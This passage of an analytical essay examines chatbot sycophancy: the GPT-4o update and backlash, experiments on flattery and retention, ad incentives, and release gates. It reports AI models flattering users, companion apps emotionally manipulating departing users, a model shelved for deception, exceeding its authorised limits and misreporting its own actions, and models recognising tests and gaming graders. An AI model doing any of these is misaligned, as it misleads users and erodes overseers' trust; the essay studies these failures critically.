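OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that "reducing sycophancy can come with reductions in user satisfaction", but said that other improvements in GPT-5 had made up for this. The statement concerns satisfaction rather than retention, and OpenAI didn't say how large the reduction was.

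### Protests and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from the menu the same day. Users protested intensely. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that AI companies should give people several months' notice before withdrawing a model, because even users without delusions can form strong bonds with one.

Some users complained for reasons other than wanting flattery. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about model releases, paraphrases a writer who had valued GPT-4o's criticism of their fiction. The writer said GPT-4o noticed symbolism and irony without prompting, while GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it clearly hadn't. Others found GPT-5 eerily artificial or objected to losing their choice of model.

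The protesters may also have had stronger feelings than most users, since someone who had confided in GPT-4o for months had much more to lose than someone who used it for occasional questions. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations to AI developers, attributed the complaint that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic to "some people online".

Altman gave way within days. "ok, we hear you all on 4o," he wrote on Reddit (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI let paying customers use GPT-4o again and planned to watch how many did before deciding when to retire it.

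OpenAI also announced on 15 August, eight days after launching GPT-5, that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question". Dataconomy quotes the company as saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. This may be true, since the experiments on receptive language described earlier found that a model can soften its wording without changing its judgement. But "Good question" is praise, and a model can say it regardless of the question's quality.

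### Letting users choose a personality

Since April, OpenAI had also been planning to address the problem by letting users choose ChatGPT's personality. In its first statement, it argued that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. GPT-5 came with four optional personalities, Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, and OpenAI reported that all of them met its internal standard for sycophancy. It later added others, such as "candid" and "friendly", and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

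These settings let OpenAI offer a warm chatbot to people who want one without making it warm for everyone. They don't remove the risk, because someone who is lonely or convinced of a strange theory may be especially likely to choose the most affirming option. An average across all users could look good even if the people who chose that option got worse advice, so OpenAI would need to test each combination of settings, including in long conversations.

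The default model also became warmer again. In October 2025, Altman promised a version of ChatGPT with a personality more like GPT-4o's, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it wrote that feedback from people who had wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By then the company had also declared Code Orange, which included a target for daily users.

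### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it was doing so because the newer models now had the qualities people had missed and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it. Only paying customers had access, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If about 50 million of 900 million weekly users paid, and paying users were no more active than others, 0.1% of all users would be nearly 2% of those with access, still a small minority. Estimates of the number of GPT-4o users range from about 100,000 in Quiroz-Gutierrez to hundreds of thousands in the Journal article.

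The Journal's sources gave another reason. OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to To Vima. Altman had come close to saying this publicly in an October livestream, when he described GPT-4o as a model that some users loved and that was causing others harm they didn't want. He promised then to keep it available to paying adults, at least for a while.

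More than 20,000 people signed petitions over the retirement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. The families suing OpenAI blame the same model for deaths. Individual cases can't establish whether GPT-4o helped more people than it harmed, but they help explain why OpenAI found it so hard to withdraw.

People inside OpenAI also credited GPT-4o with large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. Its retirement shows that the company was willing to drop a model that had brought it growth. Retiring it in February 2026 probably lost OpenAI little business, since nearly everyone had moved to newer models by then. Replacing it in August 2025 was riskier, and OpenAI partly reversed that decision within days.

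### A testing failure or a predictable result?

OpenAI mainly describes the April update as a failure of testing. It promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", to give more weight to hands-on testing and to try some updates on volunteers first. By August it had a sycophancy test and a much less sycophantic model. In October it worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to help GPT-5 respond better to people in distress.

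This account explains why such an obvious problem reached the public: Model Behavior had no sycophancy score to weigh against the A/B results. It also explains why GPT-5 improved so quickly. Some users still complain that ChatGPT flatters them as much as ever, but TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reached a different conclusion after five tests. Testing by one journalist doesn't settle the question, but it is some evidence against the complaints.

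Missing tests explain the launch decision less well, because OpenAI's own experts had noticed the problem and the company overruled them. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what tests for sycophancy would have shown if the company had run them. A poor score might have stopped the launch, but only if managers were willing to give up an update that users liked.

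Critics such as Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, see the episode as a predictable result of tuning models to please people. Shear doesn't think it is unique to OpenAI, according to VentureBeat. If a company trains models on approval and picks the one that users prefer and return to, it should expect flattery. This explains three outcomes that better tests alone would not have prevented: HH won the A/B test, GG was already sycophantic, and OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer soon after users rejected its cooler manner.

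User response did not decide everything, since OpenAI trained GPT-5 against sycophancy knowing that this could reduce satisfaction. User response also includes complaints, which led OpenAI to withdraw HH, the April update, in four days. OpenAI later made GPT-5 warmer, but this wasn't necessarily a return to flattery, since it may only have been correcting an unpleasant tone.

The evidence best fits a combination of the two explanations. Selecting models by user response seems to have kept pushing ChatGPT towards agreeableness, and how much of that agreeableness reached the public depended on what OpenAI measured and what it was willing to block. OpenAI has improved the measurement but still uses signals from user responses. When it launched GPT-5, it was still using users' preferences, among other signals, to train the system that chooses which model answers each question.

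A less obviously sycophantic version of HH might have stayed in use. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, joked that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". Users could ridicule a chatbot that described an excrement business as genius, but they would have had much more trouble recognising sycophancy in one that was slightly too encouraging about a plausible business. That chatbot might have done just as well in the A/B test.

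## Whether sycophancy brings users back

Most research on how sycophancy affects users has measured liking, trust or stated intentions, often within minutes of a single conversation. Someone can enjoy a flattering answer, trust the chatbot, say they would use it again, and never return. These findings are therefore easy to misread as evidence that sycophancy improves retention.

### After one conversation

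In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how readily 11 models take the user's side. On average, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. When users described harmful actions, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto their own work, the models sided with them 47% of the time.

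The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined quarrels were about twice as large.

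Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers as better, trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. In the live chat, that 13% increase was about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

Cheng and colleagues asked participants immediately after the conversation what they expected to do, so their conclusion that the feature that causes harm "also drives engagement" is based on stated intentions. The comparison also exaggerates the appeal of flattery. The other chatbot disapproved of the user's behaviour, so participants may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking praise. A company is more likely to be choosing between a flattering model and a balanced one.

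*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a study in which 500 people each had short conversations about a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with about a third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose another to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

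A larger experiment, reported in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), found a small effect in the opposite direction. In it, 1,510 American adults made decisions such as how to invest some money, how much to share with a stranger and what someone owed in tax. Before some decisions they talked for a few minutes to a chatbot designed to be about as sycophantic as ChatGPT, and before others to a more sycophantic version. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again.

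Participants knew that this request would determine which chatbot some of them got later, so it was more than a stated intention. The 1.5-point difference could easily be chance, but an experiment of this size would probably have detected a strong preference for more flattery. Participants cared more about the underlying model, and were 5.6 points more likely to ask for GPT-5.2 again than for GPT-4o.

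Both results can be right. Even the ordinary chatbot in the decision experiment was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting what the user was already inclined to do. For the other version, the share was 77%. Conlon and Schwardmann's interpretation is that people may like some agreement but not want more than they already get. People may also want different things when dividing money than when describing a fight with their sister.

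### Three weeks of flattery

The main trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the rest had no assigned chatbot. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

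From the start, people using the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those using the neutral one, and the difference grew over the three weeks. This is some evidence against the idea that users turned against HH, OpenAI's April 2025 update, because they had tired of flattery. But the study's chatbot supported people through one personal problem at a time, while HH also lavishly praised joke business plans.

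By the end of the trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The difference was small and the measure was exploratory, and they spent no less time with other people. The researchers statistically linked about 40% of the drop in satisfaction to how closely the chatbot matched friends and family in making people feel understood.

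The trial's closest measure of retention is its drop-out rate. About 84% of participants with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, and drop-out didn't differ significantly between the three styles. This is weak evidence of whether they would have come back on their own, because the researchers scheduled the sessions, paid participants for them and added a $10 bonus for finishing.

The trial was also too small to detect the differences that matter commercially. In the earlier churn example, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in weekly churn eventually amounted to 26 million users. With roughly 340 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of five percentage points in drop-out.

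### Heavy use and loneliness

The trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lasted slightly longer, at four weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked its 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28.

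At the end of Fang and colleagues' month-long study, people who had used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so unhappy people may have talked to it more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for what happened during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot made no difference to their loneliness.

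The study also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but the researchers point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both declines.

Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did have a comparison group. Researchers assigned some people to talk to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks and others to play word games. They found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. The heaviest users spend far more than ten minutes a day, so this result doesn't rule out harm to them. The chatbot group completed its task on 6.60 days a week and the word-game group on 6.62, which suggests that assigned use reveals little about how strongly a chatbot draws users back.

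The OpenAI and MIT trial is more informative about manner, which the researchers did assign at random. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 5.6 with the neutral one and 4.4 with text. The two voices are the fairer comparison because speaking and typing take different amounts of time. People talked to the expressive voice for about 11% longer than the neutral one, so a more engaging manner can apparently lengthen conversations. But an expressive voice isn't necessarily sycophantic, and everyone in the trial was supposed to come back each day anyway.

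A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports a survey of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode. Of the 4,076 responses, 1,743 came from very heavy users and the rest from a random sample. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, and changes to its voice or personality upset them slightly more. The survey reached only people who were still using ChatGPT and chose to answer a pop-up, so it can't explain why others had left.

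Phang and colleagues also ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. If sycophancy keeps people mainly through emotional attachment, most of the effect may be in this small group and would barely show up in an average across all users.

### Messages at the moment of leaving

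Companion apps have a more direct way to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. They ran 200 conversations with each app. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' criteria. These replies typically tried to make the user feel guilty about leaving or hinted at something they would miss.

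Rates of manipulative replies to farewells varied a lot between apps. Talkie, the MiniMax app that depends heavily on advertising, sent them 57% of the time. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that sent any, at 13.5%, although it had openly set out to improve retention. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, sent none.

To find out whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and then leave or stay as they liked. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it:

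| Reply to "goodbye" | Average time before leaving | Intention to quit (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in role-play) | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer, which De Freitas and colleagues attribute to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. They read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many users kept replying only out of politeness.

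The reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm roughly quadrupled the time people stayed, so a company that measured only time in the app would count it as a success. But the reply also made people much more likely to say they would quit. The reply hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say is more worrying, because it kept people longest without making them more likely to say they would quit.

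The researchers did not measure whether anyone came back the next day, and clinging to users also differs from flattering them. But as in Chai's experiments, longer sessions poorly predicted whether people would want to return.

### Whether people notice flattery

Flattery might stop working if people recognised it. They can when asked to look for it, but may miss it otherwise. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than the less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. But Cheng and colleagues found that people who hadn't been told to look for sycophancy often described a sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

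Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning helps. They had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A stronger version added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. Another banner said only that the chatbot was AI, and it had no detectable effect on any outcome.

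The two explicit warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their stated willingness to use it again. The warning with the larger effect on willingness to return lowered it by 0.15 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would be less willing to return than a randomly chosen person who saw no banner about 54% of the time.

The warnings did not clearly change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The experiment couldn't rule out a small reduction in how right people felt, but the warnings evidently didn't protect them much. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between how people see the chatbot and how much it influences them.

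Conlon and Schwardmann found more resistance. Before talking to the chatbot, participants said which way they were leaning. Although the ordinary chatbot mostly supported that leaning, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than people who made the same decisions without a chatbot. The more sycophantic version did not bring people closer together. The researchers suggest that people discount the flattery they are used to but not any extra. If so, a company that made its model slightly more flattering could influence users until they adjusted.

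### Users who leave because of flattery

Some users notice when a chatbot flatters them, and it annoys them. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users detected the flattery by giving the chatbot bad ideas, asking the same question from the opposite side, or comparing its answers with those of another company's model.

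Most of the reported responses did not involve leaving ChatGPT. About 8% of the discussion was about custom instructions and prompts for making it less agreeable, and some people skipped the compliments. Others stopped discussing personal matters with it and kept it for practical tasks. A few switched to other products. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up tested it with weak business logic and found that it approved of everything. The same user also reported switching to Grok, which had called one of their jokes rude.

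Many users thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to increase engagement and keep subscribers. They had no inside knowledge, so their belief is not evidence of OpenAI's motives. But suspicion can drive users away. One person had been convinced that their project would succeed, then lost all motivation when they came to believe ChatGPT had been deliberately designed to praise them.

Others valued the affirmation, particularly people dealing with trauma or isolation, and some credited it with saving their lives. By the researchers' rough keyword count, positive and negative feelings about it each made up around 10% of the discussion. A ChatGPT forum is a poor measure of how many people leave, since those who have given up on ChatGPT have little reason to post there. The forum also attracts people with strong opinions.

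Sycophancy is most likely to drive away people who need accurate work and can tell when they aren't getting it, so it could raise retention among some users and lower it among others. Suppose half of a chatbot's users mainly want emotional support, half mainly want help with work, and 2% of each group leave every week. A more flattering model might lower that rate to 1.8% in the first group and raise it to 2.2% in the second. An A/B test on all users would show no change in the overall rate in the first week.

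The mix of users would still change. After a year, about 39% of the original users who wanted support would remain, compared with 31% of those who wanted help with work. The first group would then make up 55% of the remaining users, which would skew the company's feedback as described earlier.

### What it would take to measure return

The experiments cover a narrow range of people and periods:

| Research | Participants | Time span | Closest measure of return |
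| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 people in the US | One reply or conversation | Stated willingness to use it again |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510 US adults | About an hour | Choice of chatbot for a later task |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1,161 adults | Up to 25 minutes | Time spent after saying goodbye |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 1,364 US adults | Three weeks | Drop-out from paid sessions |
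| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Four weeks | Minutes a day, with daily use required |

All of these researchers paid their participants, and most of the chatbots ran on GPT-4o or similar models that are now old. None of these studies covers teenagers or what happens after several months of use.

Company data have the opposite weakness. Chai and Meta measured users' actual behavior (retention over 30 days at Chai, engagement at Meta), but neither measured sycophancy. HH comes closest to linking sycophancy with retention, since it was plainly sycophantic and, according to four unnamed employees, made people more likely to come back each day. But it also differed from the other candidates in ways besides flattery, and the size of the gain isn't public.

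A better experiment would give new users one of two models that differed only in how sycophantic they were, leave everyone free to stop, and count how many were still using their model months later. It would need about 26,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in 30-day retention from 20% to 21%. Few academics could recruit that many, and paying people to stay would defeat the purpose of measuring whether they return by choice.

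For OpenAI, 52,000 people is about one in every 23,000 weekly users. The company has already run a similar test, comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o on real users. It measured how often each model was sycophantic, and it almost certainly knows how many of those users came back. Those figures wouldn't isolate the effect of sycophancy, though, because GPT-5 was also better at many other things.

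## What can weaken the link between growth and flattery

A company's source of revenue is the earliest point in the chain where the pressure to flatter could weaken or grow. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. Until then, OpenAI's consumer revenue had come mainly from subscriptions. Advertising gives the company a reason to want people who don't pay to talk to ChatGPT more.

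### What an extra visit earns

Suppose each message costs a chatbot company 0.1 cents to answer and everyone sends 200 messages a month. Free users see one advertisement, worth 2 cents, for every ten messages. Subscribers pay $20 a month, metered users pay 0.3 cents a message, and employers pay $25 a month for each employee. After the cost of answering, the company gains or loses these amounts:

| Source of revenue | Extra hour (30 messages) | Extra visit (3 messages) | User 1 percentage point likelier to stay another month |
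| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | +3 cents | +0.3 cents | +0.2 cents |
| Flat subscription | −3 cents | −0.3 cents | +19.8 cents |
| Usage fees | +6 cents | +0.6 cents | +0.4 cents |
| Business contract | −3 cents | −0.3 cents | +24.8 cents |

The prices are made up, but the pattern holds for a wide range of prices. A flat subscription removes a company's reason to prolong conversations but leaves it a strong reason to make users want to keep the product. If flattery makes users want to keep it, a subscription company gains more per user from flattery than an advertising company does.

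Business contracts are safer mainly because the employer, not the employee using the chatbot, decides whether to renew. An employee may enjoy hearing that every draft is excellent, but the employer is paying for the drafts. Usage fees, though, reward every extra message, useful or not. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for chatbots to serve people's long-term well-being, argues that usage-based pricing and retention targets both reward continued interaction even when less would be better for the user.

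### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's US ad pilot passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, although fewer than 20% of users saw advertisements on a given day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). By the end of August, OpenAI's annualised advertising revenue had reached $1 billion. In early December, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the figure was $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays, as EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports. Holiday shopping tends to raise advertising revenue, so the lasting figure may be lower.

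Even at $3 billion a year, advertising brings in only about 21 cents a month for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. The cheapest paid plan, Go, costs $8 a month in the United States, so OpenAI gains far more from persuading a free user to subscribe than from showing that user a few more advertisements.

OpenAI projects $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If it also reached the 2.6 billion weekly users it had earlier projected for that year, advertising would have to earn about $38 per weekly user, compared with $2.50 now. User growth alone can't produce this fifteenfold increase, so OpenAI would need to show more advertisements, charge more for each, or both. MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026) expected the share offering to add to the pressure to do so.

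Before it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, OpenAI set out limits in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It promised that advertisements would not influence answers, that it would not sell users' data to advertisers, and that some paid plans would stay free of advertising. During the test, it would not show advertisements to people it believed were under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

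The ban on advertising near mental health topics stops OpenAI from earning ad money directly from some of the conversations where flattery does the most harm, but the company can still earn it when the same person returns the next day to ask about running shoes.

The promise about time spent is harder to check, and a columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought it would be harder to keep than the promises about answers and data. The promise also doesn't cover return visits, which OpenAI treats as a sign of usefulness. In tests, Facebook's 2018 ranking change reduced time spent while daily use mostly improved, so a company can keep a promise about time and still pursue engagement.

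When OpenAI started the test in February, it restated its principles in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Under "Long-term value", it replaced the promise about time with a statement about helping people discover products. OpenAI still referred readers to the earlier principles, so it did not withdraw the promise, but repeating it in a measurable form would be more reassuring. OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust, and in August that these measures remained strong, but it published no figures either time.

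The way advertisers pay offers some protection. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales. A long, affectionate conversation that produces neither earns OpenAI nothing from those campaigns. But a conversation about whether to buy an expensive camera becomes more valuable, and a model that tells people their plans are excellent might make them more willing to buy. OpenAI keeps advertising out of its answers, so any pressure to flatter would have to be indirect, for instance if OpenAI chose between models based on total revenue. There is no public evidence that it does this.

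Advertising also does some good by funding access to AI for people who can't afford to pay, which is how Friar defended it at Davos, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day, which shows that OpenAI expects them to give more attention in exchange for more messages.

### Anthropic's refusal

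Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertising and publicized the promise during the Super Bowl. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even clearly separated ads would give the company a reason to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, although the most useful conversation might be a short one. It also points out that companies tend to expand advertising once they have built it into their revenue targets. OpenAI's projection for 2030 is consistent with that pattern.

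The promise could change, and Anthropic wrote that it would be open about its reasons if it needed to revisit the decision. It earns money from enterprise contracts and subscriptions, and most of its revenue comes from metered use, so some of the incentives in the table apply to it too.

Claude is sycophantic in some conversations even without advertising. In the study of personal guidance that Willison quoted, the rate of sycophancy was 9% overall but several times higher when people asked about relationships or spirituality.

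We can't tell from these results how much advertising matters, because no company has published the same measurement for a chatbot with advertisements. But they do show that refusing advertising isn't enough. The ordinary training described earlier is probably much of the reason.

Anthropic's classifier may also have exaggerated the differences between subjects by labeling tact as deference. People are especially likely to want tact when they describe a divorce. On spiritual matters, the frank answer isn't obvious. If someone says they felt their late mother's presence, Claude can respectfully go along with them without confirming that she was there. The study is still valuable because a company found an embarrassing result in real conversations and published it by subject.

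### Making sycophancy block a release

With a launch gate, a company sets a limit on sycophancy before it tests a candidate model. It then runs the model on a large set of conversations, scores the answers for sycophancy, and holds the model back if the score exceeds the limit. OpenAI promised in May 2025 that problems with a model's personality could block a launch in this way.

Release gates for sycophancy are practical because a company could detect a rise in flattery well before it knows whether the flattery brings people back. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sycophancy from 9% to 10%, it needs about 13,500 conversations with each model. For a rise from 25% to 30% in relationship advice, it needs about 1,250. An automated grader can get through that many quickly, while measuring a similar change in 30-day retention takes tens of thousands of people and a month.

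If the company limits only how much worse each model can be than the last, sycophancy can still rise over several releases. Suppose it starts with a sycophancy rate of 9% and allows each new model to be up to half a percentage point worse. Eight releases could raise the rate to 13% with every one staying within the limit. A fixed ceiling of 10% would block the third release. The company should also set separate limits for different subjects, because a large improvement in answers about spreadsheets could otherwise hide a decline in advice about marriage.

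A release gate for sycophancy has to test the model as people will use it, including the system prompt, memory and any optional personality. It also needs a limit on the opposite fault, because a company that tested only for sycophancy could release a model that users find unpleasant. Anthropic uses the term "wet blanket" for responses that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more of these responses.

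OpenAI has shown that it will cancel a release over a model's behaviour. In September 2026 it confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within authorised limits and one on reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

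The decision disrupted OpenAI's plans, since the company had expected the model to power both ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The decision is much better evidence that a test can stop a launch than the promise of May 2025. GPT-6.1 Astra had bad numbers, whereas testers of HH, the flattering GPT-4o update, had only an impression to set against good ones.

A gate for sycophancy would be harder to enforce, though. OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers don't want an agent that lies about the work it has done. But a model that flatters people slightly too much might be the most popular candidate. We don't know of a case where a company withheld a model for failing a sycophancy test even though users preferred it.

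OpenAI also made the decision alone. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives it credit but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The same concern applies to a sycophancy gate that a company can loosen when a competitor is gaining on it. OpenAI replaced the cancelled model with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Altman then said that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritise that in upcoming releases, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Users had legitimate complaints, many about the model misunderstanding what they wanted, so this goal needn't mean flattery. But a company pursuing it should also have a sycophancy gate.

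### Who sets the tests

Companies report large improvements. Anthropic found that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on measures of sycophancy and encouraging delusions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that, after an update to how the model responds to people in distress, it gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards. Google announced reduced sycophancy when it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025 but gave no figure.

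These results aren't comparable because each company chose its own prompts and definition, and usually its own grader. A large relative improvement can also leave a lot of sycophancy if the earlier model was bad. OpenAI's figure, unlike the others, comes from tests for responses that break its policies on mental health and unhealthy attachment, so a model can pass them and still praise a weak novel.

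OpenAI's more recent system cards make sycophancy harder to follow. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for simulated mental health conversations, deception while coding, and obeying restrictions, but none for sycophancy in its sections on safety, health and alignment. A broader test may include sycophancy, but without a separate score like the one OpenAI reported for GPT-5, readers can't track it from one model to the next.

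The change in emphasis is understandable, because models now do long tasks for people, and a false report about a deleted file can do more harm than flattery. But ChatGPT's users still ask about personal matters such as their marriages, where flattery remains a concern.

Automated grading is another weak point, because a model trained against an automated grader may learn what the grader misses. OpenAI used language models to grade its tests on emotional reliance and mental health, which makes large tests affordable. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing answers that AI graders score highly, which might not match what the user intended. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

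Outside testing would help with some of this. Anthropic has released Petri, its automated tool for auditing a model's behaviour, so other people can run the same sycophancy tests on several companies' models. In 2025, Georgetown Law pointed to public sycophancy datasets and asked what score a model had to reach before OpenAI would release it. Developers can train on public tests, however. An outsider could learn more from a random sample of real conversations than from any fixed set of prompts, but users would have to trust the outsider with their private information.

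### Measuring benefit as well as use

A gate compares one candidate model with a limit, so it may miss slow changes in what a company rewards. A long-running comparison group could reveal them. The company would keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on a model trained without clicks or other user signals, and give everyone else the ordinary model. After six months, it could compare how often each group came back, how sycophantic their conversations were, and how people felt about the advice.

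If eight releases each made the model a third of a standard deviation more flattering, comparing each release with the last would show only small changes. A company could measure the total change by keeping a comparison group of users on a model that stays as flattering as the original. Both models would need the same improvements in knowledge and coding, or the company couldn't tell whether users were responding to the flattery or to a smarter chatbot. This requirement makes the experiment expensive, and no AI company has published results from one.

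Comparison groups are useful only if the company measures something besides usage. Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring outcomes that appear days or weeks later, such as less regret and steady progress towards a goal. They recognise that these outcomes are hard to train on for the same reasons that retention is. A company could still use them to choose between models.

Suppose it asks people two weeks after a conversation whether they regret following the advice:

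| Candidate | Change in return visits | Users who regret the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current model | | 8% |
| A | +2% | 8% |
| B | +3% | 10% |

A team with only a usage target would release B, while a team that also had to keep regret from rising would release A and give up one percentage point of growth. Because the rule still lets the company pursue growth, the company is more likely to keep it through a bad quarter.

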